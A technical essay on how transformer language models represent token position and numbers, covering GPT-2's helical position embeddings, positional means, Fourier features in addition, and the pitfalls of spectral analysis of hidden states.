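The positional embedding table in the smallest GPT-2 has 1,024 rows, one per position, and 768 columns. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, analyzed it with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first three directions account for about 90% of the variance among the rows. In a plot of these three, successive positions trace a helix, circling an axis as they move along it.

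An ideal helix has the form

$$p_n = c + n\,a + r\big(\cos(\omega n)\,u + \sin(\omega n)\,v\big),$$

where $p_n$ is the vector for position $n$, $c$ is a fixed point, $a$ is the step along the axis, $r$ is the radius, $\omega$ is the angle per token, and $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Each column of such a table is a constant plus a steady slope plus one sine wave, and the wave has the same period in every column. This accounts for two older observations that Yedidia mentions: many single columns look like sine waves, and the similarity between rows rises and falls periodically.

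Yedidia examined nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five from Stanford, and found a clear helix in all but gpt2-xl, the largest OpenAI model. The Stanford helices have more loops and are less regular. The ends of the table also deviate from the curve. Position 0, which Yedidia left out, is always an outlier, and position 1,023 is another. In OpenAI's models, the first hundred or so positions stray from the helix, and three directions fit the other 924 rows considerably better.

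*Learned Transformer Position Embeddings Have a Low-Dimensional Structure* (Wennberg and Henter, 2024) examines twelve versions of BERT and of ALBERT, a more compact relative. In each model, 4 to 10 directions account for half of the variance in the position table, compared with 27 to 238 for the word embeddings. The leading components form pairs with the same period, like a sine and a cosine. In albert-base-v2, where ten components cover nearly the whole table, the strongest frequencies include 1, 5, 15 and 49 cycles over the 512 positions, or periods of about 512, 102, 34 and 10 tokens.

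Together, the slow wave can give the rough position and the faster ones can refine it. Wennberg and Henter compare the components to binary digits, because about ten of them cover $512 = 2^9$ positions. The comparison is loose, since the frequency would double from one binary digit to the next, while these frequencies grow three- to fivefold at each step.

They also explain the outliers at the two ends. In these models the first and last tokens are always special markers, and the model uses only the sum of a marker's embedding and its position vector. Adding any vector to the embedding and subtracting it from the position vector doesn't change the sum, so training leaves the first and last position vectors largely arbitrary.

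### Positional means in deeper layers

A position table describes only the input to the first layer, and rotary models have no table at all. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, use averages to find a comparable record at any layer. They split the hidden state of token $t$ in text $c$ into four parts:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}.$$

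Here $\mu$ is the global mean over all texts and positions. The positional mean $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average hidden state at position $t$ over all texts, minus $\mu$. The context mean $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average over all positions in text $c$, minus $\mu$. The last term is what remains of the hidden state after subtracting the other three.

Suppose one coordinate takes the values 1 and 3 in one two-token text and 5 and 11 in another. The global mean is 5. Subtracting it from the averages at the two positions, 3 and 7, gives positional means of −2 and 2. Subtracting it from the averages of the two texts, 2 and 8, gives context means of −3 and 3. For the last token of the second text, these add up to $5 + 2 + 3 = 10$, but the actual value is 11, so the leftover is 1. There is a leftover because position matters more in the second text than in the first, which a sum of separate averages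 cannot express. Song and Zhong acknowledge that the leftover is not negligible, as it contains information about specific tokens.

They applied the split to four pretrained models, using 6,400 samples and positions up to 512. They left out the first token, which draws so much attention that it distorts the plots. The results for OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, are averages over layers:

| Model | How it marks position | Width of hidden state | Estimated directions in positional means | Relative size |
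|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | learned table | 768 | 11.4 | 0.84 |
| BERT | learned table | 768 | 12.5 | 0.78 |
| BLOOM | penalty on distant tokens in attention | 1,024 | 10.2 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 | RoPE | 4,096 | 9.4 | 0.14 |

The relative size compares the strongest direction of the positional means with that of the full hidden states, after subtracting the global mean from both, so a value of 0.84 does not mean that position accounts for 84% of the variation. In GPT-2, the relative size stays above 0.97 through layer 8, then falls to 0.48 at layer 11 and 0.08 at the last layer. Song and Zhong suggest that the model no longer needs the position by then, since the last layer feeds directly into the prediction.

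All four models appear to use about ten directions for position, but for Llama 2 this number is weak evidence of a position code. In a rotary model like Llama 2, the positional means before the first layer can differ only by chance or because some tokens are more common at some positions, yet the estimate there is already 6 to 8 directions.

Song and Zhong's other measure, the stable rank, divides the total energy of the positional means by the energy in their strongest direction. It is about 1.9 in most layers of GPT-2 and very close to 1 in most layers of Llama 2. A circle would have a stable rank of 2 because it needs two equally strong directions, so it cannot be the main shape in Llama 2.

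Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) averaged hidden states over texts and the middle layers in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* and found the same contrast. GPT-2 showed regular curves in every pairing of the first six principal components. In the original LLaMA, another rotary model, the early positions formed a long tail that led into a dense cloud of later ones. Ning and colleagues could not tell whether RoPE causes this shape or whether hidden states become more alike as attention averages over more preceding tokens. In either case, a helix describes models with a learned position table much better than it describes rotary models.

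#### Evidence that the curve is smooth

To measure smoothness, Song and Zhong scaled each positional mean to length one and put the dot product of every pair in a matrix $G$. They then took the DCT of $G$ along both axes. In GPT-2, the ten lowest frequencies on each axis account for over 99% of the sum of squared coefficients. These frequencies have periods of roughly 100 tokens or more, by the formula $2N/k$.

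This percentage overstates how much of the energy is slow. Write $P$ for the matrix with one positional mean per row and $F$ for the DCT. Then $G = PP^T$, and its transform is

$$FGF^T = (FP)(FP)^T.$$

The diagonal entries of this matrix are already the energies of the positional means at each frequency, summed over all coordinates. Squaring them again overstates the share of the strongest frequencies. If two uncorrelated waves had 90% and 10% of the energy, the first would get 99% under this measure.

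The smooth shape does not depend much on the kind of text. The ten lowest frequencies still explain 99.5% in GPT-2 on computer code and 95.6% in BLOOM on random tokens. The BLOOM result is especially useful because random tokens have no sentences or topics that could produce a slow curve. BERT is less smooth, with 70.2% on code.

Training data matter too. Song and Zhong trained a small transformer only on addition problems, written out digit by digit. Its ten lowest frequencies explain about 50%, even though its inputs have at most 33 tokens, so ten frequencies are almost a third of the total. The model solved over 99% of problems with numbers of the lengths it had trained on, but only 8 to 33% with shorter ones. Song and Zhong suspect that the jagged positional means cause this failure. They observed both in the same model but did not test whether one causes the other.

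The layers of GPT-2 must add positional structure of their own, because the principal components of the positional means become much larger from layer to layer. Each layer adds to its input, so the position table could appear in every layer by being copied forward, but copying would leave the components the same size. Song and Zhong reject copying as the explanation because hidden states grow more than a hundredfold from the input to the last layer and have almost no similarity to the input vectors. This is weaker evidence, since the input is still one term in the sum and large additions would hide it.

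Attention probably uses this structure. The score between a query and a key is a product of two hidden states, so Song and Zhong could separate the part that comes only from the two positional means. In over 43% of GPT-2's heads, this part is largest between a token and itself for at least 80% of positions. Because the positional means vary smoothly, nearby tokens score almost as high, so the head attends to tokens near the current one. This explanation requires the means to follow a smooth curve, which doesn't have to be a wave.

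### Why similarity by distance produces waves

Waves appear whenever the similarity of two positions depends only on the distance between them. Let $G_{mn}$ be the dot product of the vectors for positions $m$ and $n$, and suppose first that the $N$ positions lie on a circle, so that the last is next to the first. Then $G_{mn} = g(m-n)$ for some function $g$ that repeats every $N$ steps. Multiply $G$ by a wave with $k$ cycles and substitute $r = m - n$:

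$$\sum_{n} g(m-n)\,e^{i2\pi kn/N} = e^{i2\pi km/N}\sum_{r} g(r)\,e^{-i2\pi kr/N} = \lambda_k\, e^{i2\pi km/N}.$$

Multiplying $G$ by a wave with $k$ cycles gives the same wave multiplied by a number $\lambda_k$, so the wave is an eigenvector of $G$. The numbers $\lambda_k$ are the Fourier transform of the similarity function. Because $g(r) = g(-r)$, the sine and the cosine with $k$ cycles have the same $\lambda_k$. PCA removes the constant part and then finds the eigenvectors of $G$, so it returns these pairs, and plotting the two waves in a pair against each other traces a circle.

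Take the four seasons as an example. Let each season have similarity 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0.2 with the opposite season. Then

$$\lambda_0 = 2.2, \qquad \lambda_1 = \lambda_3 = 0.8, \qquad \lambda_2 = 0.2.$$

The total without the constant part $\lambda_0$ is 1.8, and the slowest pair of waves accounts for 1.6 of it, or 89%. The four vectors lie almost exactly on a circle, although nobody specified one.

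A text has two ends, so the sum over $n$ stops at the first and last tokens. If similarity fades over a short distance, the missing terms hardly matter in the middle of a long text, and waves are still approximate eigenvectors. The errors are larger near the ends. When similarity falls exponentially with distance, the eigenvectors remain sines and cosines, but their periods no longer fit the length. With four positions and a similarity that halves at each step,

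$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&\tfrac12&\tfrac14&\tfrac18\\ \tfrac12&1&\tfrac12&\tfrac14\\ \tfrac14&\tfrac12&1&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac18&\tfrac14&\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad G\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\\-1\\-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\\-1\\-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The values 2, 1, −1, −2 lie on a sine wave with a period of six tokens. Neither the DFT nor the DCT of four values uses a wave with that period, so both would need several coefficients to represent it.

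Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove both versions of this result for word vectors. They start from the fact that simple word embedding models, which learn only from how often words occur near each other, approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of a matrix with entries $\log(P_{ij}/P_iP_j)$. $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities. For two months, the entry depends mainly on the interval between them, so the months form a closed loop, while years, which have a beginning and an end, form an open curve. The predicted shapes closely match word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal vectors of large language models.

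These results concern the meanings of words, but the algebra applies equally to token positions. The original transformer's sinusoidal encodings satisfy the condition by design, as the survey *Position Information in Transformers* (2021) points out. For one sine-cosine pair,

$$\sin(\omega m)\sin(\omega n)+\cos(\omega m)\cos(\omega n)=\cos(\omega(m-n)),$$

and the full dot product is a sum of such terms. Wennberg and Henter suggest that these encodings lack the symmetry because the products between different positions are weak. However, the identity holds exactly, however weak the products are.

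The symmetry in learned tables has to come from training. One reader of Yedidia's post suggested that it helps attention look back a fixed number of tokens. On a circle, moving back five tokens is the same rotation from every starting point, so a head can apply one rule throughout the text. A straight line would also allow a single rule, because the move would always be the same shift. Another reader suggested that layer normalization rules out a long line because it rescales the vectors, and that a curve can fit many distinct positions into a limited space. Both ideas are plausible, but neither reader tested them.

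### Waves from smoothness alone

PCA can also return waves when nothing in the data oscillates. Suppose every column of a position table is a random signal in which each value is half the previous one plus fresh noise. With enough columns, the similarities between the rows approach the four-by-four matrix above, up to a constant factor. PCA subtracts each column's average and then returns 2, 1, −1, −2 as the first component, which is a sine wave with a period of six tokens. The second component is 1, −1, −1, 1, and plotting the two against each other gives an arch.

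Neuroscientists have met the same problem in recordings of brain activity. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) showed that smooth signals, and brief signals that only shift in time, produce oscillating principal components. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording connect this result to a 1992 paper by Hancock, Baddeley and Smith, who ran PCA on natural images and got Fourier-like components. Dyer and Kording warn that very different datasets can have similar principal components, and that plots of the leading components often look meaningful when they are not.

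A theorem by Song and Zhong leads to the same caution. Let $D_m$ be the largest $m$-th-order difference between neighbouring entries of the similarity matrix, after mirroring the matrix at its edges and scaling the differences by the length $T$ of the text. Then a matrix $\hat G$ that uses only $k$ slow waves satisfies

$$\frac1T\,\lVert G-\hat G\rVert_{\mathrm{op}} \le \frac{6}{(8k)^m}\,D_m,$$

where the norm on the left measures the largest amount by which the error can stretch a vector. The smoother the matrix, the fewer waves it needs. Small numbers of directions, low frequencies and spiral plots all follow from smoothness, so they should count as one finding rather than three.

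The pattern of frequencies can help tell a real oscillation from this artefact. When similarity fades steadily with distance, as in the random example, the slowest wave has the most energy and each faster one has less, without gaps. The peaks in albert-base-v2 at 1, 5, 15 and 49 cycles skip many slower frequencies. The similarity between its position vectors must therefore rise and fall as distance grows, which smoothness alone would not produce. A helix with several turns passes the same test, because its fast wave appears among the first three components, ahead of slower ones. Smoothness alone would be enough to explain a helix with a single turn.

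Even a real oscillation in the table may be a by-product of the training data. Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months occur together and still found the months arranged in their usual circle. The use of many other words also varies with the time of year, and their statistics are enough to restore the circle. The circle can therefore form without the model needing to calculate with months. Only an intervention, such as removing the wave, can show that a model computes with it, and some of the clearest such experiments concern arithmetic.

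### Addition with waves over number values

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, took Fourier transforms over the values of numbers instead of over token positions. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, on addition questions such as "Put together 15 and 93". The numbers added went up to 260, so every answer is a single token between 0 and 520. The model got 99.74% of the test questions right.

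At the last token of the question, each attention module and each MLP adds a vector to the hidden state. Zhou and colleagues multiplied this vector by the model's output matrix to get a score for each of the 521 possible answers, then took the DFT of the scores, arranged in numerical order of the answers. A wave with a period of 10 in these scores raises the scores of all numbers with the same last digit. So the spectrum describes how a module's output affects the answer.

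In both MLP and attention modules, the strongest fast waves have periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Only the MLPs also have strong slow waves. In the example, whose answer is 108, the MLP in layer 33 favours even numbers, while the attention module in layer 40 mostly contributes waves with periods 5 and 10. The model reaches the answer gradually, and between layers 20 and 30 its provisional answer is rarely right but often within 10 of the correct number.

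Any function that repeats every ten numbers is a sum of a constant and waves with periods 10, 5, $10/3$, 2.5 and 2. The four peaks are all at periods in this list, which means that a number's score depends strongly on its last digit. The remaining period, $10/3$, appeared when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the model on multiplication. A table with one entry per last digit would have the same five periods, so the spectrum alone does not show that the model handles the digit as a set of waves.

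Slow and fast waves complement each other. If a wave of period $P$ has its peak at the right answer, an answer that is off by $e$ scores lower by $1-\cos(2\pi e/P)$ times the height of the wave:

| Error | Period 520 | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00007 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The slow wave has nearly the same value at 108 and 109, and the fast waves have the same values at 108 and 118. A sum of both kinds can single out 108. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the period-2 wave, 99.59% of the model's answers were correctly even or odd. When they kept only the period-520 wave, over 96% of the answers were wrong, but they clustered around the right number.

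#### Removing frequencies

Zhou and colleagues then filtered the modules' outputs by replacing each output vector with the closest vector whose scores contain none of the unwanted frequencies. They set the boundary between low and high frequencies at index 50, a period of $520/50 = 10.4$, so the high frequencies include the whole last-digit family.

| Modules filtered | Accuracy without low frequencies (%) | Accuracy without high frequencies (%) |
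|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1 | 78.4 |
| MLP | 35.9 | 98.1 |
| Both | 5.9 | 27.1 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly determines its remainder, for instance whether it is even. The model's errors fit this account. When low frequencies are removed from the MLPs, the model still gets the last digit right but misses by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100. When high frequencies are removed from attention, its errors are all smaller than 6.

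The split between attention and the MLPs is only partial, though. Removing high frequencies from the MLPs alone lowers accuracy by less than two points, but removing them after attention has lost its own lowers it by about 51 points. Similarly, removing low frequencies from attention has little effect by itself, but once the MLPs have lost theirs, it lowers accuracy from 35.9% to 5.9%. Each kind of module can evidently make up for part of what the other has lost, so filtering one kind at a time underestimates what it contributes.

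These experiments show that the model depends on certain frequencies in its modules' outputs. They leave open how it gets from two waves for the numbers in the question to one for their sum. In principle, it could use

$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b),$$

which requires multiplying features of the two numbers. Wennberg and Henter point to a "clock algorithm" of this sort that Nanda and colleagues found in transformers trained on modular arithmetic, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. Zhou and colleagues did not trace such a calculation in GPT-2-XL.

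#### Where the number waves come from

The waves are present before the first layer. Zhou and colleagues took the DFT of each column of GPT-2-XL's embeddings for the numbers 0 to 520 and again found peaks at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Other pretrained models have similar peaks. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from scratch, the peaks were absent and accuracy was 94.44%, with every answer within 2 of the correct one. Apparently the model had learned to estimate the size of a sum but not to compute remainders.

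The effect was larger in the smallest GPT-2. It reached 53.95% when trained from scratch, and 100% in each of five runs when pretrained token embeddings were held fixed and all its other weights started at random. This is good evidence that pretrained embeddings contain something that makes addition much easier to learn, but weaker evidence that the waves are responsible, because the experiment replaced the embeddings as a whole. Removing only the last-digit family from the pretrained embeddings would be a more direct test.

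Zhou and colleagues also examined models without fine-tuning. Given four worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion) showed the same peaks. Most of their wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 (93% for GPT-J and 73% for Phi-2). So were all the wrong answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 87% of those from PaLM-2, three models whose internals the team could not inspect. Such errors are consistent with storing numbers as waves, but a model that added digit by digit and sometimes failed to carry would also make them.

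Later work groups numbers with other ordered concepts, such as years. Karkada and colleagues cite 2025 papers by Engels and colleagues and by Gurnee and colleagues, which found that language models arrange years and number lines along one-dimensional curves with "ripples", or extra bends. Models use these curves to count up and down, and can represent the number of characters in a line of text with a curve of the same shape. Karkada and colleagues interpret the ripples as the faster waves that accompany the slow ones whenever similarity depends only on distance.

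Their formula for cyclic concepts shows how quickly those faster waves weaken. If similarity falls exponentially over a characteristic distance $\sigma$, and the whole cycle has length 2, the energy of the wave with $n$ cycles is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$, the second wave has 27% of the first one's energy and the third has 12%. Such a spectrum can account for slow waves that encode a number's size, but it has no peak at a period of 10. A peak there requires the similarity between two numbers to rise again when they are 10, 20 or 30 apart. This could happen if numbers with the same last digit occur in similar contexts. Round numbers may also have particular uses, such as in prices or estimates, and similarity would then depend on more than distance. When Zhou and colleagues grouped GPT-2's number embeddings, they found clusters both by size and by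 whether a number is a multiple of 10. Karkada and colleagues tested their predictions on months and years, so the origin of the last-digit waves remains open.

### Remainders repeat, but places in a text do not

The waves also match the structure of the problem. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers added, however large they are. The value of a wave with a period of 10 depends only on a number's last digit, so it is the same at 108 and 118. Months repeat in a cycle too (five months after November is April), so a circle suits them.

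Token positions have no such relation, because nothing in language starts over every 10 or 100 tokens, and sentences and paragraphs vary in length. A wave in a position code gives the same value to places that the model may need to tell apart. For example, the wave with a period of about 102 tokens in albert-base-v2 takes nearly the same value at tokens 37 and 139, although nothing about a text connects them. The code therefore needs other waves, or the drift along the axis of a helix, to separate such places. Numbers need slow waves for the same reason, but their fast waves also record the last digit, which is useful in itself. The repetition of fast waves in a position code has no meaning, but these waves help measure distances, since a shift of five tokens is the same rotation everywhere.

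## Why do global frequency bases describe positional structure poorly?

A token's position can mean its index, counted from the start of the text, or its place relative to events in the text, such as a newline, an opening quotation mark or the start of a sentence. Song and Zhong's positional means describe the average effect of the index, and a few low frequencies capture them well. The criticism that sines and cosines describe position poorly applies to position relative to events.

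### Averaging over texts hides events

Smooth positional means do not imply that hidden states change smoothly in any single text. Suppose a coordinate is 0 throughout the first sentence of a text and 1 afterwards. It jumps once in every text, at a token $\tau$ that differs from text to text, so its average at index $n$ is

$$\mathbb E[x_n] = P(\tau \le n),$$

the share of texts whose first sentence has ended by then. If first sentences are equally likely to end anywhere between tokens 10 and 50, the average climbs in a straight line over those forty tokens, although no text contains a ramp. A few slow waves fit the ramp well and the jumps badly. In the decomposition by Song and Zhong, most of each jump goes into the leftover term.

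Even a token's position index can have abrupt effects on the hidden state. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of left-to-right models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They recorded whether each MLP neuron was on or off at each of 2,048 positions in encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code. Some neurons switch on only within certain position ranges, whatever the text. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons together cover every position. A neuron adds a vector to the hidden state when it switches on, so these neurons add steps to it. The steps may arise when an MLP applies a threshold to a smooth position code. Larger models rely less on these neurons.

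Researchers have also found neurons that follow events in the text. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) describes a neuron in a translation model that is strongly negative at the beginning of a sentence, near zero in the middle and strongly positive at the end. Sentences end at different indices, so the neuron cannot be following the index alone. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) found a neuron in an English–Spanish model that is positive inside parentheses and negative outside them. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studied how a language model tracks its place in a line of text to predict the line break.

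An index is a poor guide to such places because the distance to an event varies. Golovneva, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Position Encoding*, show how this limits attention. Suppose an attention head has to find the most recent token of type x, and its scores are the sum of a content part and a position part. The content part gives every x an advantage $\Delta$ over other tokens. To favour the latest x over earlier ones wherever they are, the position part has to fall by at least some $\delta$ per token of distance. An x that lies $i$ tokens back then scores lower than an irrelevant current token once

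$$i > \frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

With $\Delta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the head fails beyond ten tokens.

Golovneva and colleagues therefore built a model that counts events. For each query $q_i$ and earlier key $k_j$, it computes a gate $g_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 and defines the distance as

$$p_{ij} = \sum_{m=j}^{i} g_{im}.$$

This counts tokens if all gates are 1, and sentences if they are 1 only at full stops. In one test, small models had to recall the bit that followed the latest "write" instruction. When more irrelevant instructions came between that instruction and the recall than in training, the error rate was 20.3% with RoPE, 21.7% with absolute position encodings and 4.9% with the event counter. This shows that counting events helps with such tasks, but not that ordinary language models do it.

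### One event in eight tokens

Suppose a coordinate is 0 outside a quotation and 1 inside it, and a text of eight tokens ends with a three-token quotation:

$$x = 0,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,1,\,1,\,1.$$

Without the scaling factor $1/\sqrt 8$, its DFT coefficients have these magnitudes:

| Index $k$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 3 | 2.41 | 1 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.41 | 1 | 2.41 |

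All eight values are nonzero, although the signal consists of two constant stretches. If the quotation comes at the start, the signal is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. This is the original signal shifted circularly by three places, which multiplies each $X_k$ by $e^{-i2\pi\cdot 3k/8}$. That factor has magnitude 1, so the table stays the same. The power spectrum therefore cannot distinguish a quotation at the beginning from one at the end.

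The move does change the phases, and that of $X_1$ goes from 90° to −45°. The inverse DFT recovers every value exactly from the magnitudes and phases together, so a global basis loses no information, but the description becomes less compact and harder to read.

A single step in a text of 512 tokens needs only three numbers: the value before it, the value after it and the token where it occurs. The DCT typically needs about fifty of its slowest waves before the total squared error is as small as that of getting one token wrong by the full height of the step. And every coefficient mixes contributions from all the events in a text. For $M$ spikes of height 1 at tokens $n_1, \dots, n_M$, the power without the scaling factor is

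$$|X_k|^2 = M + 2\sum_{a<b}\cos\!\left[\frac{2\pi k\,(n_a-n_b)}{N}\right].$$

This formula depends only on the distances between spikes, so a power spectrum can help show how far apart events tend to be, but not where they are.

The DCT's energies do change when an event moves, but the change is misleading. When the three-token quotation is at either end of the eight tokens, index 1 (period 16) has 1.40 of the total energy of 3, and index 2 (period 8) has 0.21. When the quotation moves toward the middle, giving the signal 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, index 1 has 0.08 and index 2 has 1.24. The event seems to become faster, although only its position has changed.

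Summary measures leave out more. For example, *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026) reduces the DCT energies of a layer to two numbers. One is the share of energy above a cut-off. The other is an effective number of waves,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big),$$

where $p_k$ is the share of energy at index $k$. The quotation has an effective number of 3.5 at either end of the text and 3.9 in the middle position above. Spectral filters keep more information about location, because they transform the remaining waves back with their signs or phases intact. The filtered signals of Tamkin and colleagues can still show roughly where something happened.

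Power spectra work best for stationary signals, whose statistics are the same throughout. In such a signal, the similarity of two tokens depends only on the distance between them, and waves are the natural basis. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared the hidden states of two pretrained language models with an artificial stationary signal. In the models, the correlation between two hidden states depended on their position in the text as well as the distance between them. The estimated number of dimensions that the hidden states occupy also grew steadily with position. In the artificial signal, both measures stayed nearly constant across positions.

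Lubana and colleagues also found that the preceding 500 hidden states could account for up to 80% of the variance of the current one. This shows a strong dependence on context, but a stationary signal can have that too, so the first two results are better evidence of nonstationarity. Those results mainly show that the statistics drift with token position, as one would expect if later tokens draw on more context. Testing whether the statistics also change abruptly at events would require aligning texts by those events.

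### Ripples around an edge

A filter that removes fast waves blurs an edge and can also create ripples around it, which engineers call ringing. The table shows the eight-token signal after a filter that keeps only the lower half of the DCT indices, and after a simple average over each token and its neighbours:

| Token | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
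| DCT indices 0–3 | 0.08 | −0.05 | −0.13 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.10 |
| Three-token average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

The DCT filter removes less than 8% of the signal's energy, yet it produces a dip at token 2, three tokens before the quotation begins. The jump is a sum of many waves, and away from the edge these waves cancel one another. The filter removes the fast waves, which leaves the cancellation incomplete.

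Keeping more waves makes the ripples narrower but hardly lower. In a long text, the first overshoot stays at about 9% of the height of the jump until the filter keeps nearly all the waves. If we keep indices 0 to 33 of 512, which are the three slowest bands of Tamkin and colleagues, ripples with a period of about 31 tokens appear around every sharp jump. Someone could mistake them for a rhythm in the text.

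A gentler filter can avoid ringing. The three-token average never overshoots, because it averages actual values with no negative weights. However, it separates fast waves from slow ones less cleanly and blurs the edge. Ringing is therefore an argument against sharp cut-offs, which a researcher can avoid without giving up Fourier methods.

### Sentences have no fixed length

Golovneva and colleagues note that a sentence can have anywhere from ten to hundreds of tokens. A coordinate that rises through each sentence and resets at the next, as the neuron in the translation model might do in a longer text, therefore has no fixed period. If every sentence had 20 tokens, the coordinate's spectrum would have sharp peaks at periods of 20, 10, 6.7 tokens and so on. When lengths vary, a wave that fits one sentence soon goes out of phase with the others.

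We can estimate how soon. Let sentence lengths be independent and roughly normally distributed, with mean $L$ and standard deviation $s$. With each further sentence, the average alignment between a wave of period $L$ and the sentence boundaries shrinks by a factor of

$$e^{-2\pi^2 s^2/L^2}.$$

If the standard deviation of sentence length is a tenth of the mean, the factor is 0.82, and the wave stays roughly aligned with the sentences for several sentences. If it is half the mean, the factor is 0.007, and the alignment is lost after one sentence. A single frequency therefore can't track sentence boundaries in ordinary prose, though it might track lines of verse or table rows of equal length.

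The best reply is that a band of frequencies covers a range of periods, so variation on the scale of sentences adds energy to the band even if no single wave fits it. The filters that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues learned agree closely across languages, which supports claims about a range of timescales but doesn't justify reading a peak at 20 tokens as "the sentence frequency".

### The same index in a longer text

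The period of a DCT index depends on the length of the text, so averaging spectra index by index over texts of different lengths mixes timescales. Converting each index to a period first removes most of this problem. For a step at token $m$, the energy at period $P$ is proportional to $\sin^2(2\pi m/P)$, apart from factors that do not depend on $m$. The pattern over periods therefore depends on where the step occurs, however much text follows. A shorter text only samples this pattern at fewer periods.

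Müller-Eberstein and colleagues rescale their learned filter to the length of each input. For an input of 128 tokens, the rescaling averages groups of four neighbouring weights, so the constant term shares a weight with the waves whose periods are 1,024, 512 and 341 tokens in a full-length input. A filter that keeps only the constant term in long texts would therefore weaken that term in short ones. This could matter for topic, where the average over the text is the most useful part. Giving the constant term a separate weight would prevent this.

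### Tokens the model has not read

Filtering with a whole-text DCT mixes later tokens into earlier ones. Verma and Pilanci (2024), in *Towards Signal Processing In Large Language Models*, consider this a major drawback of the method of Tamkin and colleagues, because a model that learns to predict the next token must not have access to later text. This rules out using such a filter inside a left-to-right model and is a serious problem for probes of one. It matters less when a researcher only wants to describe hidden states after the model has read the text, because all the states are then available and the power spectrum is not fed back into the model.

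A causal filter avoids the problem because it combines only current and earlier values,

$$y_n = \sum_{j=0}^{J-1} h_j\, x_{n-j}.$$

Verma and Pilanci put 144 such filters, each seven tokens long, between the layers of a small GPT-like model with eight layers. Training sets the weights $h_j$, and the model adds the filtered signals back to the hidden states. They report that this model learns faster and predicts better than the same model without filters. Each token is a single character, so one filter covers about a word. Even if the filters act at all seven gaps between layers, they reach back only 42 characters on their own. The experiment supports causal filtering at short range but provides little evidence about sentences or paragraphs.

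Causal filters also respond late, because they use only current and earlier values. When a signal steps to a new level, an average over the latest seven values has moved only four sevenths of the way there by the fourth token at that level. A filter that also uses later values can centre its response on the step.

Another option is the short-time Fourier transform, which Verma and Pilanci describe as the usual tool for signals that change over time. It multiplies the signal by a window that is zero outside a stretch of the text and takes the DFT of the result, so its building blocks are local. For example, splitting the eight tokens into two windows of four gives 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 1, 1. All coefficients of the first window are zero, and those of the second have magnitudes 3, 1, 1 and 1, so the quotation must be in the second half. Within that window, the magnitudes again don't show where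 it begins. Shorter windows locate it better but cannot distinguish slow waves much longer than the window. If a window ends at the current token, the transform is causal as well.

### A spike at the first token

In many left-to-right models, the first token is an attention sink, meaning that it attracts a great deal of attention, and it also has a very large hidden state. Only the size of the hidden state distorts a spectrum computed from hidden states. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) calls the large values massive activations and shows that they are distinct from attention sinks, although the two usually occur together. Massive activations appear at a few tokens and in a few coordinates, and they are often several orders of magnitude larger than typical values.

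Suppose one coordinate is 100 at the first of 512 tokens and varies with a typical size of 1 at the others. The first token then contributes $10{,}000$ of about $10{,}511$ units of energy, or 95%, so the spectrum of the coordinate is essentially that of a lone spike. For a spike of height 1 at the first token, the energy at every DCT index above 0 is

$$C_k^2 = \frac{2}{N}\cos^2\!\left(\frac{\pi k}{2N}\right).$$

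This falls gradually from the slowest waves to the fastest. In a long text, the lower half of the indices has a share of

$$\int_0^{1/2} 2\cos^2\!\left(\frac{\pi u}{2}\right)du = \frac12+\frac1\pi \approx 0.82.$$

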